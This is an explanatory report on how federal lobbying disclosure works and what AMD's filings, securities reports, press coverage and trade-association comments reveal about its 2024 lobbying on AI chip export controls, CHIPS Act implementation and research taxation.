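# AMD's 2024 federal lobbying on AI chip export controls

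## What lobbying reports disclose, and which chip rules were in force in 2024

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American designer of processors, including the Instinct MI300 series of AI accelerators, which are chips built to train or run AI models. Its federal lobbying reports for 2024 show how much it spent and which subjects it raised, including export controls, but not what it wanted the government to do about them.

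### Who files, and when

The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995 requires organisations and firms that lobby the federal government to register and then report every quarter. The U.S. Code defines a lobbyist as someone paid for services that include more than one "lobbying contact", unless lobbying takes up less than 20 percent of that person's work for the client over three months. An employer of a lobbyist must register if its lobbying expenses or income also exceed a threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements* give the 2024 thresholds as $14,000 of expenses a quarter for an organisation with its own lobbyists and $3,000 of income from a given client for a lobbying firm. These rose to $16,000 and $3,500 in January 2025.

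The quarterly lobbying report is called an LD-2. A company that employs lobbyists files one in-house report covering all its own lobbying, with its total lobbying expenses. A hired lobbying firm files a separate outside-firm report for each client, with its income from that client. Both are due 20 days after the quarter ends, or on the next business day if that day isn't one. The deadlines for 2024 were April 22, July 22, October 21 and January 21, 2025.

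### What goes on the form

Each quarterly report gives a single amount, which filers estimate in good faith and round to the nearest $10,000. If the amount is under $5,000, they tick a box instead. Rounding alone can change a quarterly figure by up to $5,000 and a yearly total by up to $20,000, which hardly matters for a company spending hundreds of thousands of dollars a quarter but can be significant for a small outside contract.

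An in-house report also shows which accounting method the company used. Method A uses the LDA's definition of lobbying. Methods B and C use tax-law definitions, which, unlike the LDA's, include state lobbying and "grass-roots" campaigns aimed at the public. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a company that picks a tax method may not subtract those extra costs. Totals from two companies are properly comparable only if both used the same method.

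Filers also report the subjects of their lobbying. They pick general issue codes from a fixed list, such as TAR for tariffs and TRD for other trade matters. Export controls have no separate code, so filers usually report them under TRD with other trade issues. Under each code, the filer describes the specific issues in free text, with bill numbers and references to executive actions where practicable. The guidance says the public must be able to understand from the entry alone what the lobbying was about, so a bill number by itself is not enough.

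The descriptions can satisfy that rule and still reveal little. In one chip-related filing republished by ProPublica, a news organisation, the text under trade reads in part "export controls - including amendments to Export Administration Regulations (EAR)". A client could have written this whether it wanted looser or tighter rules.

For each issue code, filers also list the bodies contacted (the House, the Senate and any federal agencies) and the lobbyists who worked on that code. Filers should name the most specific agency available. For example, a company that lobbied the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export control rules and decides on licences, should name BIS and not just its parent, the Commerce Department. New lobbyists must disclose senior government posts and congressional staff jobs they held in the previous 20 years.

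The U.S. Code (2021) sets out the full contents of a quarterly lobbying report. The report has no field for the position the client took, the officials its lobbyists met, or the money spent on each issue. A report with six issue codes has one dollar figure for all six. Dan Auble, a senior researcher at OpenSecrets, the nonprofit that compiles LDA reports into yearly totals, told a user of the data in *Income vs Expenses* that nobody can calculate an accurate amount spent on any one issue.

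### Influence that leaves no trace

The LDA's definition of a lobbying contact excludes testimony to a congressional committee, including written testimony submitted for the hearing record. It also excludes written comments filed in a public proceeding, such as a chip company's comments on the public docket of an export rule. These exemptions do little harm to transparency, since anyone can read the testimony and comments, and both usually reveal far more about a company's position than an LD-2 does.

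Other exemptions cover less public channels, including communications made while serving on a federal advisory committee and written answers to an official's request for specific information. BIS has an advisory committee for information systems, with members from industry and government. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reports in *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* that BIS consulted this committee when drafting the chip rules.

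The statute counts talks about "the administration or execution" of a federal programme, including licences, as lobbying contacts only if they are with a "covered official": a member of Congress or a congressional aide, someone in the White House, a senior appointee, or another official in a policy-making post. Discussing a pending licence application with the head of BIS therefore counts, but discussing it with a career licensing officer normally does not.

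Lobbying reports also reveal little about lobbying by chief executives. A chief executive rarely spends a fifth of their time lobbying, so they usually do not count as a lobbyist under the Act. If they fly to Washington to see a cabinet secretary, guidance from the U.S. House of Representatives requires the company to include the cost of the trip in its total, including the plane ticket and a share of the executive's salary. But the form does not include the executive's name. As the statute is worded, it need not include the department either, because the list of agencies covers those "contacted by lobbyists". The most important meeting of a quarter may therefore appear only as a few thousand dollars within a rounded total.

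GAO audits a random sample of LD-2 reports every year, and two of its audits together cover 2024. For reports from July 2024 to June 2025, GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimates that filers could document the amount in 94 percent of reports, all issue codes in 87 percent, and all named lobbyists in 80 percent. Among reports that listed federal agencies, filers could document all of the agencies in 81 percent. Missing documentation does not prove that an entry is false, because the law does not require lobbyists to keep these records.

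GAO's *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025) has the more telling result. The audit sampled 100 reports from July 2023 to June 2024, and filers amended 23 of them after GAO contacted them. They amended 19 at least partly to correct which chambers or agencies they had lobbied, while only seven amendments changed the dollar amounts. The list of bodies contacted therefore deserves more caution than the dollar figure. Neither audit was designed to check whether the reports covered all the lobbying that took place.

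### Why the two kinds of report do not add up

Adding a company's in-house lobbying reports to those of the firms it hired counts some money twice. The House and Senate offices that run the system read the LDA as requiring a company with its own lobbyists to report all its lobbying expenses, including everything it pays outside firms, whether or not those firms also file reports. The company must also include the share of its trade association dues that the association spends on lobbying.

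A hypothetical company spends $280,000 on its own staff and office in one quarter, pays Firm A $60,000 and Firm B $40,000, and pays dues of which $20,000 goes to lobbying. Its in-house report should show the full $400,000. Firm A and Firm B also report their $60,000 and $40,000 as income, so adding the three reports gives $500,000. That overstates the company's spending by $100,000, or $400,000 over four such quarters. The correct total is the in-house figure alone. The outside firms' reports are still useful because they name the firms' lobbyists, whom the company's own report leaves out, and may describe the issues differently.

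The rule also provides a rough check, since an in-house figure should exceed the sum of the outside fees for the same quarter. If it does not, someone has probably made a mistake. Where a company employs no lobbyists and files no in-house report, only the outside firms report, and it is correct to add their figures together.

### The chip rules behind the words "export controls"

An LD-2 from 2024 that mentions export controls on chips could refer to any of several rules, some in force and some still in draft. All of them work through the export licence, which is permission from BIS to ship a controlled product to a given destination or customer.

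BIS released the first of these rules on October 7, 2022. It required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip both had a processing score of at least 4,800 (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it expected to refuse them unless the exporter produced enough evidence to the contrary. The rule closed the Chinese market to the most powerful AI accelerators, but a designer could keep a chip's full processing speed, slow its connection to other chips and sell it there without a licence.

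The same rule added new "foreign direct product" controls, which, according to GAO, covered certain foreign-made chips if their makers relied on particular US technology, software or equipment. AMD is fabless, meaning it designs chips and pays other companies to manufacture them, and its accelerators are made in Taiwan. Shipping them directly from there to China still required the licence.

On October 17, 2023, BIS released two more rules, one on manufacturing equipment and one on chips. The chip rule dropped the connection-speed test and relied on the processing score, renamed total processing performance (TPP), and "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip fell into the strictest class if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The density test was meant to stop buyers from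 combining many small, efficient chips to get the same computing power.

The MI300X, AMD's leading accelerator in 2024, had a TPP of roughly 20,900, based on AMD's stated peak speed of about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is more than four times the limit, so a modest redesign would not have brought the chip under it.

BIS created a second class, below the strictest, for somewhat weaker chips. An exporter could notify BIS of a planned sale of these chips to China and learn within 25 days whether it needed a licence. BIS had received 66 notifications by the time of GAO's report in December 2024. Even weaker chips needed no licence under the performance limits. Companies could therefore design chips to stay within those limits, and AMD designed an accelerator for China.

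The October 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to some 40 more countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which were both planning large AI data centres. A company headquartered in China needed a licence even for chips delivered to its data centres in other countries. The presumption of denial applied only to Macau, to countries under a US arms embargo (including China) and to companies based in those places, so a sale to a Gulf buyer was much more likely to be approved than a sale to China. Gulf sales still required an application, which the Defense, Energy and State departments also reviewed. BIS had up to 90 days to decide or to refer the case to the president.

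At the end of September 2024, BIS eased licensing by extending its existing "validated end user" programme to data centres. An operator in one of the licence countries could submit to a security review once and, if approved, receive controlled chips without a new licence for every shipment. China and other embargoed countries could not take part. Any benefit to AMD depended on its customers gaining approval.

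BIS released the last rule, the AI diffusion rule, after the year had ended, on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) lists 18 favoured partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, whose companies could buy largely freely. BIS kept its presumption of denial for China. Most other countries, including the Gulf states, India and Switzerland, each got an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, which a government could double by giving assurances to Washington. BIS would refuse licences beyond the cap, though data-centre operators with special approval had separate quotas.

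The limit of 790 million TPP per country over three years equals about 37,800 of AMD's MI300X chips, and it is shared among AMD, Nvidia and every other American supplier. A small buyer could also buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or just under 1,300 MI300X chips, without a licence.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the diffusion rule. On May 13 the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. This removed the caps and the worldwide licence requirement but kept the 2022 and 2023 controls, so an MI300X still needed a licence for China or the Gulf but not for India or Switzerland. The diffusion rule did not limit AMD's sales in 2024. It may well have shaped the company's lobbying, since BIS was preparing the rule that year, and fourth-quarter lobbying reports were due eight days after its release.

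## AMD's 2024 reports: spending, issues and agencies

AMD reports on its own lobbying every quarter, so the public database run by the House and Senate should hold four in-house reports for 2024, under registrant number 294030. Their wording, the amounts they give, and the agencies and lobbyists they name have not been established, nor has the yearly total that OpenSecrets compiles from them. The closest evidence is AMD's in-house report for the first quarter of 2025 and the reports of an outside firm that began lobbying for the company in 2020.

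Longer-run totals do not show what AMD spent in any single year. Legis1, a company that sells congressional data, counted 235 lobbying reports for AMD between 2003 and late 2025, totaling about $34.8 million. Nearly $30 million of that came from in-house reports. The larger figure probably counts outside firms' fees twice, so the smaller one is the better measure of AMD's spending.

### The report for the first quarter of 2025

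AMD (2025) reported lobbying expenses of $590,000 for January to March 2025 using Method A, which leaves out state lobbying. According to AMD's *Public Policy Engagement*, the company has also hired consultants in California and Texas in recent years.

AMD listed Grant Gardner, Sarah Badawi and Timothy Keating as lobbyists under each of the three issue codes it chose. It marked Keating as new, so he probably does not appear in the 2024 reports.

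| Issue code | Specific issues | Bodies contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology (SCI) | "outbound investments; CHIPS Act/CHIPS Design/CHIPS implementation (no specific legislation)" | House, Senate, Executive Office of the President, White House Office, Commerce, Energy, State, Treasury |
| Trade (TRD) | "Export control rule changes (no specific legislation)" | House, Senate, Executive Office of the President, White House Office, Commerce, State, Treasury |
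| Taxation (TAX) | Corporate tax reform; Section 174 of the tax code; H.R. 802, the STAR Act of 2025 | House, Senate |

"Outbound investments" refers to government limits on American investment in sensitive technology abroad, mainly in China. The Treasury administers these limits, which is probably why AMD listed them under science and technology but not under tax.

Only the trade entry is about export controls, and it has just four substantive words. They could refer to the AI diffusion rule, which BIS had released that January and could still change. They could also refer to the older chip rules or to a change that AMD hoped for but BIS had not proposed.

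The list of agencies is only slightly more informative. AMD named the Commerce Department rather than BIS specifically, so its lobbyists may have spoken to BIS, to the commerce secretary's office or to both. AMD did not list the Defense Department, which helps review chip export licences. It may still have dealt with the department, since talks with career licensing staff usually go unreported.

### Why the $590,000 covers more than the three issues

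Training slides from the Public Affairs Council (2024), an association for corporate lobbyists and other public affairs staff, explain how companies should fill in an in-house report. The amount includes outside firms' fees and trade association dues, but the issues are only those that the company's own registered lobbyists worked on. A company leaves out issues that only its unregistered employees handled, and it does not report its outside consultants' contacts.

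Part of AMD's $590,000 may have paid for work on subjects that its own report doesn't list. Trade associations could account for some of that spending. AMD contributes more than $25,000 a year to each of several groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Business Roundtable, and it typically places members on the boards of its associations.

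Dues also make quarters hard to compare. The Public Affairs Council says that a company that pays a full year's dues in one quarter must report the whole lobbying share in that quarter. A dues payment can therefore raise a quarter's reported spending even if the company lobbied no more than before. For this reason among others, multiplying $590,000 by four would not give a reliable figure for 2025, let alone for 2024.

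The subjects are a safer guide to AMD's 2024 lobbying than the amount. Export controls, CHIPS Act implementation and research taxation were all under debate that year, and AMD is unlikely to have ignored any of them. But the wording must have differed in part, because the STAR Act did not become H.R. 802 until 2025. The 2024 version was H.R. 9183, so a search of the 2024 reports for "H.R. 802" would miss any lobbying on it.

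### The outside firm

ProPublica's *Lobbying Relationship*, a page that compiles one firm's filings for AMD, shows about $960,000 in lobbying spending over 16 quarterly reports, an average of $60,000 each. The firm is probably Forbes Tate Partners of Washington, because its founders, Jeff Forbes and Daniel Tate, are among the 15 lobbyists listed. The reports run from the second quarter of 2020 through the first quarter of 2024, judging by the sequence of quarters and the bills mentioned.

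Most of the bills led up to the CHIPS Act. The list begins with the CHIPS for America Act of 2020 and includes the Senate's 2021 competition bill and the FABS Act, which proposed a tax credit for chip manufacturing. It also includes several annual defence bills. In the one for fiscal year 2021, Congress first authorised the chip programmes but did not fund them.

One entry is for the Small Bank Holding Company Relief Act of 2023, which AMD almost certainly did not lobby on. The bill's number is H.R. 4346, which in the previous Congress was the number of the bill that became the CHIPS and Science Act. Bill numbers start again with each Congress, so the firm most likely cited the CHIPS Act by its old number in a 2023 report, and the database matched that number to the wrong bill.

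By the end of the period the firm was working on the Act's implementation. Its entries list this work alongside "the semiconductor industry", "trade", "manufacturing", "supply chain" and "AI". A tax entry covers an "advanced design tax credit" and a fix to the rules on deducting research costs. A defence entry cites the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2024 by its public law number, which was assigned in late December 2023, so the firm must have written that entry for its report on the last quarter of 2023 or the first of 2024. None of the entries mentions export controls, though "issues related to trade" could include them.

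The firm reported contacts with the House, the Senate and the Commerce Department, a much shorter list than in AMD's own report for early 2025. Several of its staff had experience in Congress. Forbes had been staff director of the Senate Finance Committee, which writes tax law. Stacey Rolland had worked for Nancy Pelosi and at the Treasury, Jeff Strunk for House Speaker John Boehner, and Samantha McLean for Senator Ted Cruz until 2023. The 15 may not all have worked on the account at the same time.

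The engagement seems to have continued through 2024, although the firm's fees for the last three quarters are unconfirmed. Quiver Quantitative, a website that republishes lobbying disclosures, found an outside-firm report for AMD from the first quarter of 2025 with the same $60,000 fee and nearly the same wording. AMD's in-house total of $590,000 for early 2025 should include this $60,000, which leaves about $530,000 for its own staff, dues, travel and any other firms.

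At least one of AMD's later lobbying firms was not involved in its 2024 lobbying. The firm began working for AMD in August 2025, according to a filing in the U.S. Senate database.

### Why a company without factories lobbies on the CHIPS Act

Most of the CHIPS Act's money for the chip industry goes to companies that build factories in the United States. AMD builds none, so it cannot apply for a factory grant, and its direct interest is in research funding and tax. It can benefit indirectly, because grants help its suppliers expand. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures AMD's accelerators, won a grant for its factories in Arizona, and AMD announced in April 2025 that it would have its next generation of server processors made in that state.

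The Act provided $11 billion for research and development. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, helped advise the Biden administration on how to use it, according to *Lisa Su*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks corporate influence on government. Su co-led a semiconductor working group within the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The working group recommended that the Commerce Department establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center, run jointly with industry, which would spend 30 to 50 percent of its funding on a broad research agenda. It also proposed a $500 million investment fund for chip startups.

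A company that only designs chips can receive research money of this kind, but not factory grants. The working group's advice shows that AMD's most senior executive had a say in the programme through a federal advisory committee, which lobbying reports do not cover. It does not show that AMD sought any of the money for itself.

The tax issues concern AMD's own costs more directly. Section 174 of the tax code governs how companies deduct research spending. Until 2022, companies could deduct all of it in the year they spent it. The 2017 tax law then required them to spread the deduction over five years for research in the United States and 15 years for research abroad, with only half a year's share in the first year.

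If a profitable company spends $100 million on chip design in the United States and deducts it all immediately, it saves $21 million in tax that year at the 21 percent corporate rate. If it has to spread the deduction over five years, it can deduct only $10 million in the first year, which saves $2.1 million. It recovers the other $18.9 million later, so the change only delays the tax saving. But if the company increases its research budget every year, the delay raises its tax bill every year.

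A design credit would be worth more. The CHIPS Act created a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip factories, but it doesn't directly help a company that owns no factories. The STAR Act would create a 25 percent credit for semiconductor design, and Legis1 reports that AMD has explicitly supported it. If all $100 million in the example qualified, the credit would cut the company's tax bill by $25 million. This saving would be permanent, unlike the benefit of a faster deduction.

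AMD's position is clearer on tax than on exports. As a chip designer, it almost certainly wanted the bill to subsidise chip design to pass, and its outside firm's phrase "amortization fix" implies that AMD saw the Section 174 change as a problem. The phrase "export control rule changes" doesn't indicate whether AMD supported or opposed the changes.

The meaning of "CHIPS Design" in the 2025 report is less clear. AMD listed it under science and technology without naming a bill, and listed the STAR Act separately under tax. The entry may refer to research programmes for chip designers, or to the same tax credit AMD sought through the STAR Act.

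### No mention of China, the Gulf or a chip

Neither the three AMD entries from early 2025 nor the outside firm's descriptions of its work mention China, a Middle Eastern country or a chip. Filers don't have to list products on the form, so the omission of the MI300 series is unremarkable. Another company's 2024 filing shows that leaving out countries and rules was more of a choice.

Synopsys' *Lobbying Report* (2024) covers April to June of that year. Synopsys makes chip design software, and export controls also limit its sales to China. The report's trade entry lists "U.S.-China relations" and two export control bills. H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act, would have made it easier for the Commerce Department to restrict exports of AI systems. H.R. 8152, the Remote Access Security Act, would have extended export controls to remote use of restricted technology, such as when a Chinese company rents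 chips in a data centre abroad. Synopsys also cited the law behind the export rules, the regulations themselves, and both a Senate bill and an executive order on outbound investment.

| | Synopsys, second quarter of 2024 | AMD, first quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Country named in the trade entry | China | None |
| Export control bills | H.R. 8315 and H.R. 8152 | None |
| Law or regulations cited | Export Control Reform Act and Export Administration Regulations | None |
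| Executive branch bodies listed under trade | Commerce, State, Treasury, National Security Council | Commerce, State, Treasury, Executive Office of the President, White House Office |
| Position taken | Not stated | Not stated |

AMD's phrase "no specific legislation" may be accurate, because BIS makes its chip rules by regulation, and a company that lobbied only on those rules would have no bill to cite. Such a company could still name the rule, but AMD's report doesn't, so readers can't tell which one it had in mind. The Synopsys report cites two bills, so readers can look up what they would do and guess why the company cared.

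The extra detail still does not show whether Synopsys supported or opposed the two bills, because the company wrote "all provisions" after each, which could fit either position. Both bills were also relevant to AMD, because a law on remote access would affect cloud companies that buy its accelerators. It has not been established whether AMD lobbied on either bill in 2024.

AMD was more specific in its in-house report for the last quarter of 2025, filed with the U.S. Senate. Under science and technology, it listed "AI diffusion and policy", the Chip Security Act and the GAIN AI Act. The first bill would require a way to check the location of exported AI chips, and the second would give American buyers priority over buyers in China and other restricted countries. Because the detail in AMD's entries on export controls varied, the 2024 reports were not necessarily as vague as the one from early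 2025.

### The political action committee

AMD's political action committee (PAC) gives money to candidates for federal office, which is separate from lobbying. Federal law bars companies from donating directly to those candidates, but a company can set up a PAC that collects voluntary contributions from its employees. AMD created its PAC in 2005. AMD says the PAC's board chooses the recipients and must act in the company's interests, without regard to executives' private political preferences.

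ProPublica's *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. Pac* shows spending of $37,500 for the "2024 cycle", receipts of $82,120 and $67,555 in hand at the end of 2024. An election cycle normally lasts two years, but the $37,500 equals the spending in the PAC's reports for calendar 2024 alone. Its two reports for 2023 add $33,000, for a full-cycle total of $70,500.

Either figure is small compared with AMD's lobbying spending. The PAC spent less in all of 2024 than the outside firm typically charged for one quarter. The PAC's money also doesn't belong in a lobbying total, because it comes from employees and the PAC reports it to the Federal Election Commission under a different law.

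AMD also states on its undated policy page that it takes part in political activity only through its PAC. However, the Revolving Door Project reports that AMD gave $1 million in January 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump. Companies may legally give to super PACs, which can spend without limit but cannot donate to candidates. If the report is right, this donation was more than 14 times what AMD's own PAC had spent in the previous two years, and it would not appear in the PAC's accounts or AMD's lobbying expenses.

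## What other records show about AMD's aims

Lobbying reports leave out the position a company took, so readers have to infer AMD's aims on exports from other records. Press reports, securities filings, Senate testimony and trade association letters clearly show that AMD stood to gain sales from looser rules, but they show much less about what it asked the government to do.

### A weaker accelerator for China

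The most specific evidence concerns the MI309 chip. AMD designed it for Chinese customers and hoped the Commerce Department would clear it for sale, according to Lee and Hawkins (2024) in *AMD, like Nvidia, tried to make a weaker chip*. Unnamed sources told the two Bloomberg reporters that the chip was less powerful than AMD's accelerators for other markets and that AMD had designed it to meet the export rules. US officials told AMD that it was still too powerful and that selling it would require a licence from BIS.

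AMD did not immediately comment, and BIS declined to comment. The reporters could not say whether AMD was applying for the licence or which Chinese company wanted the chip. Any application would have faced the presumption of denial. The article doesn't give the chip's specifications, so it isn't clear which limit the chip exceeded. AMD may have learned that it needed a licence through the 25-day notification process.

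If the sources were right, AMD wanted to sell AI accelerators in China and was willing to build one to fit the existing rules, which is different from asking for new rules. Asking a regulator whether a product needs a licence is a commercial request, and AMD's export lawyers or engineers could have made it to career licensing staff without creating a reportable lobbying contact. If AMD's lobbyists raised the chip with a senior Commerce appointee, the contact belonged in a lobbying report, but a vague entry about trade would have been enough. AMD's lobbying reports therefore could not confirm or disprove the sources' account.

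### What AMD told investors

A later warning to shareholders is consistent with the MI309 account. AMD wrote in its *Form 10-K* for 2024, its annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, that it had "no assurances BIS will agree" that products designed to fall below the licensing thresholds were exempt. It also warned that licences might arrive late, come with conditions it could not accept, or never arrive, which made shipments hard to forecast.

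Besides affecting the Instinct accelerators, the controls required AMD to get licences to send China certain Versal chips, which are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. AMD had to notify BIS 25 days before shipping some other Versal chips.

China was a large market for AMD as a whole:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $23.6 billion | $22.7 billion | $25.8 billion |
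| Revenue billed to China, including Hong Kong | $5.2 billion | $3.4 billion | $6.2 billion |
| China's share | 22% | 15% | 24% |

AMD's revenue from China rose by 82 percent in the first full year after the October 2023 rules, so those rules did not stop AMD from doing a great deal of business there. These figures cover every AMD product, including ordinary processors for PCs and servers, so they don't show how many accelerators AMD sold in China. They also assign sales by the customer's billing address, which may not be where the chips ended up.

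AMD had other reasons to follow export and trade policy. It holds stakes in two joint ventures with Higon, a Chinese chip company, and earned $48 million in royalties from them in 2024. In 2019, BIS put Higon and the ventures on its Entity List of foreign parties that exporters need a licence to supply. AMD also bought $1.7 billion of chip assembly and testing in 2024 from ventures it part-owns with affiliates of another Chinese company, Tongfu Microelectronics. AMD warned investors about tariffs and about retaliation by foreign governments.

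AMD told investors in its 10-K that tighter export controls could reduce its sales. That risk gave it a motive to oppose the controls, but AMD did not tell investors that it was lobbying against any rule. Public companies must disclose material risks, and they tend to describe them broadly because shareholders may sue over an omission. A 10-K is therefore good evidence of what could hurt AMD but poor evidence of what it asked officials to do.

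### Licences for the Gulf

AMD's discussion of export risks does not name the Middle East and covers the Gulf states only through the codes BIS uses for groups of countries. AMD's revenue table has no line for the region either. Sales billed there would fall under "other regions", which brought in $554 million in 2024, or about 2 percent of revenue. Sales to the Gulf could have been higher than that, because an American or Taiwanese server maker could have bought the chips and shipped them on.

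In May 2024, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that US officials had slowed licences for large shipments of accelerators to the Middle East. AJOT carried the article as *US is slowing AI chip exports to Middle East by Nvidia, AMD*. Over the previous several weeks, officials had delayed or not answered applications, including some for customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. They wanted time to work out a strategy, partly because Chinese companies might gain access to American chips through Gulf data centres. They were also negotiating over who would manage and secure the data centres.

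AMD, Nvidia, Intel and the accelerator startup Cerebras declined to comment. The article names AMD as one of the chipmakers affected but does not describe any AMD application or customer. There is no known evidence, in the press or in AMD's filings, that AMD pressed officials over the delays in 2024. It may well have done so privately, since a company with a stalled application has good reason to ask about it.

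### Chips in Russian weapons

AMD's best-documented dealings with the government over exports in 2024 concerned American chips found in Russian weapons, not AI. In September 2023 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, chaired by Richard Blumenthal, began examining how such chips continued to end up there. The inquiry covered AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, and the subcommittee held a hearing with all four on September 10, 2024.

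*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, called the industry's efforts "abjectly lacking". The four companies it examined, including AMD, still exported more than 550 times as much to Kazakhstan, a suspected route into Russia, in 2023 as in 2021. Staff described AMD's internal audits as the "most lacking" of the four because AMD did not routinely audit its export controls each year. AMD had not audited its compliance department since the invasion of Ukraine, and explained that it had found no specific problem that called for an audit.

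Staff also thought AMD could have spotted suspicious buyers sooner. After BIS gave the company customs data in early 2024, AMD ran a special search with a commercial risk program and found 11 more entities that might be diverting its chips. It reported them to BIS in June.

AMD did better than the others on one point, its replies to "trace requests." Investigators send these to a manufacturer to learn who bought a chip they recovered from a weapon. AMD took three to four months to reply, but staff judged it the only one of the four to give useful answers.

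Tiffany Scurry, AMD's chief compliance officer, replied to the criticism at the hearing, saying that AMD had stopped all sales to Russia and Belarus soon after the invasion (Scurry 2024, *Testimony of Tiffany Scurry*). She said the recovered chips were typically FPGAs, many of them years old, and that some were counterfeit or mismarked. She also disputed AMD's share of the suspicious trade. AMD's products accounted for none of the total in 18 of the subcommittee's 27 published figures for sales to selected countries, a single unit in two, and less than 3 percent in the other seven.

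Her figures support the claim that AMD was a minor supplier to those countries. They don't address the complaint about audits, which AMD effectively conceded by promising to audit its export control processes in 2025. Blumenthal also doubted that Russia was building its most modern weapons with 16-year-old chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Chipmakers Say They're Improving Their Ability to Review Products*. Scurry told the senators that AMD's traces had found no chips designed or made after the invasion.

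The dispute brought AMD into contact with many of the same officials as the AI chip rules did, so it matters for reading the company's lobbying reports. Scurry described a "regular and ongoing dialogue with multiple federal agencies" on diversion, and expected a call the day after the hearing with the Commerce and State departments about examining recovered chips. Earlier in the year, officials from BIS, State and the Treasury had met the chief executives of all four companies and asked them to do more. AMD named the same three departments, Commerce, State and the Treasury, under trade in its lobbying report for early 2025.

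Much of this contact, including the testimony, would not have counted as lobbying. But if an AMD lobbyist called a senator's office about the staff report, that call belonged in AMD's report for the third quarter of 2024, most likely under trade. "Export controls" would accurately describe both that call and a request to allow MI309 sales to China. AMD's 2025 phrase, "export control rule changes", suggests lobbying about the content of the rules more than about compliance, though BIS was also changing its Russia rules in these years.

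### Trade associations and advisory posts

BIS received 41 public comments on its October 2023 chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), but it is unclear whether AMD wrote any of them. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which AMD pays dues, set out what it wanted in a 21-page comment submitted on January 17, 2024 (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2024).

Two of SIA's requests suited a company in AMD's position. In one, SIA asked BIS to let exporters use the 25-day notification process for data-centre chips with a total processing performance below 4,800 but a high performance density. The October 2023 rule had put those chips in the strictest class. A cut-down accelerator for China could easily be such a chip, although it is not known whether the MI309 was.

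SIA also asked BIS to speed up licences for competitors' comparable products whenever it approved one company's chip. Customers rarely switch suppliers once they have built a chip into their products, so the first company licensed could keep their business. AMD sold fewer accelerators than Nvidia, so it had good reason to fear that Nvidia would be licensed first. AMD also warned investors that it could suffer if competitors did not face similar restrictions.

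Late in the year the associations turned to the draft AI diffusion rule. SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024) is a letter that SIA, the Information Technology Industry Council and three other groups sent to the White House on December 20. The groups opposed country caps on AI chips and warned that countries in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East might turn to Chinese suppliers. They also complained that BIS had not consulted them properly and lacked the staff to run a worldwide licensing system. BIS released the rule 24 days later and kept the caps.

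The letter is the clearest sign of what AMD may have wanted for the Gulf, since AMD belongs to two of the five groups that signed it. But an association's letter is a compromise among its members. SIA says its members account for more than 99 percent of the American chip industry by revenue, so they include AMD's rivals and companies that make no accelerators. AMD may have helped write the letter or simply not objected to it.

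SIA did not oppose all export controls, and in its comments on the final diffusion rule it called them "an important tool for safeguarding national security" (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025). SIA's lobbying total for 2024 is unconfirmed. As a rough guide, the Revolving Door Project puts SIA's spending since the start of 2025 at $3.8 million in a profile last updated in or after July 2026.

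Lisa Su held at least two federal advisory posts in 2024, one on President Biden's science council and one on the Department of Homeland Security's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which advised on the use of AI in critical infrastructure. The posts gave her access to senior officials but no formal role in writing export rules, and there is no evidence that she used that access to discuss exports. The Revolving Door Project also describes her as chair of SIA's board as of 2026, but her role there in 2024 is unconfirmed.

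### The arguments over the controls

SIA's main argument against broad controls is that they reduce the money available for research. Customers abroad buy more than 80 percent of American chips, and China alone accounted for 35 percent of US chip sales in 2022. Companies use that revenue to design the next generation of chips, so a rule that cuts sales may eventually shrink the technological lead it was meant to protect. SIA adds that foreign customers avoid American parts even when no rule applies, because they fear one will later.

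It also argues that broader controls help Chinese competitors more. If Washington restricts only the very best chips, a Chinese competitor faces enormous costs to reach a small market. Restricting weaker chips too gives that competitor a large protected market, which can pay for its progress.

The best reply is that most of this revenue was never at risk. AMD's sales to China grew strongly in 2024 even though its leading accelerators needed a licence. China was trying to replace American chips anyway. A senior BIS official told GAO that China aimed to overtake the United States and its allies, in part by dominating AI and semiconductors. Selling China more accelerators would not obviously have changed that aim.

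The case for the controls starts with BIS's warning that China could use advanced chips to modernise its military, develop nuclear weapons and conduct espionage. The Chinese government also encourages private companies to work with the military, so an exporter often cannot tell who will finally use a chip. On this view, restricting the chip itself is safer than trying to screen every buyer. The Biden administration's stated aim was to keep as large a lead as possible, so the controls can succeed even if China continues to advance. *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), published by CNAS, a Washington think tank, praised the October 2023 rule for taking "essential steps" but told BIS that it needed an explicit strategy.

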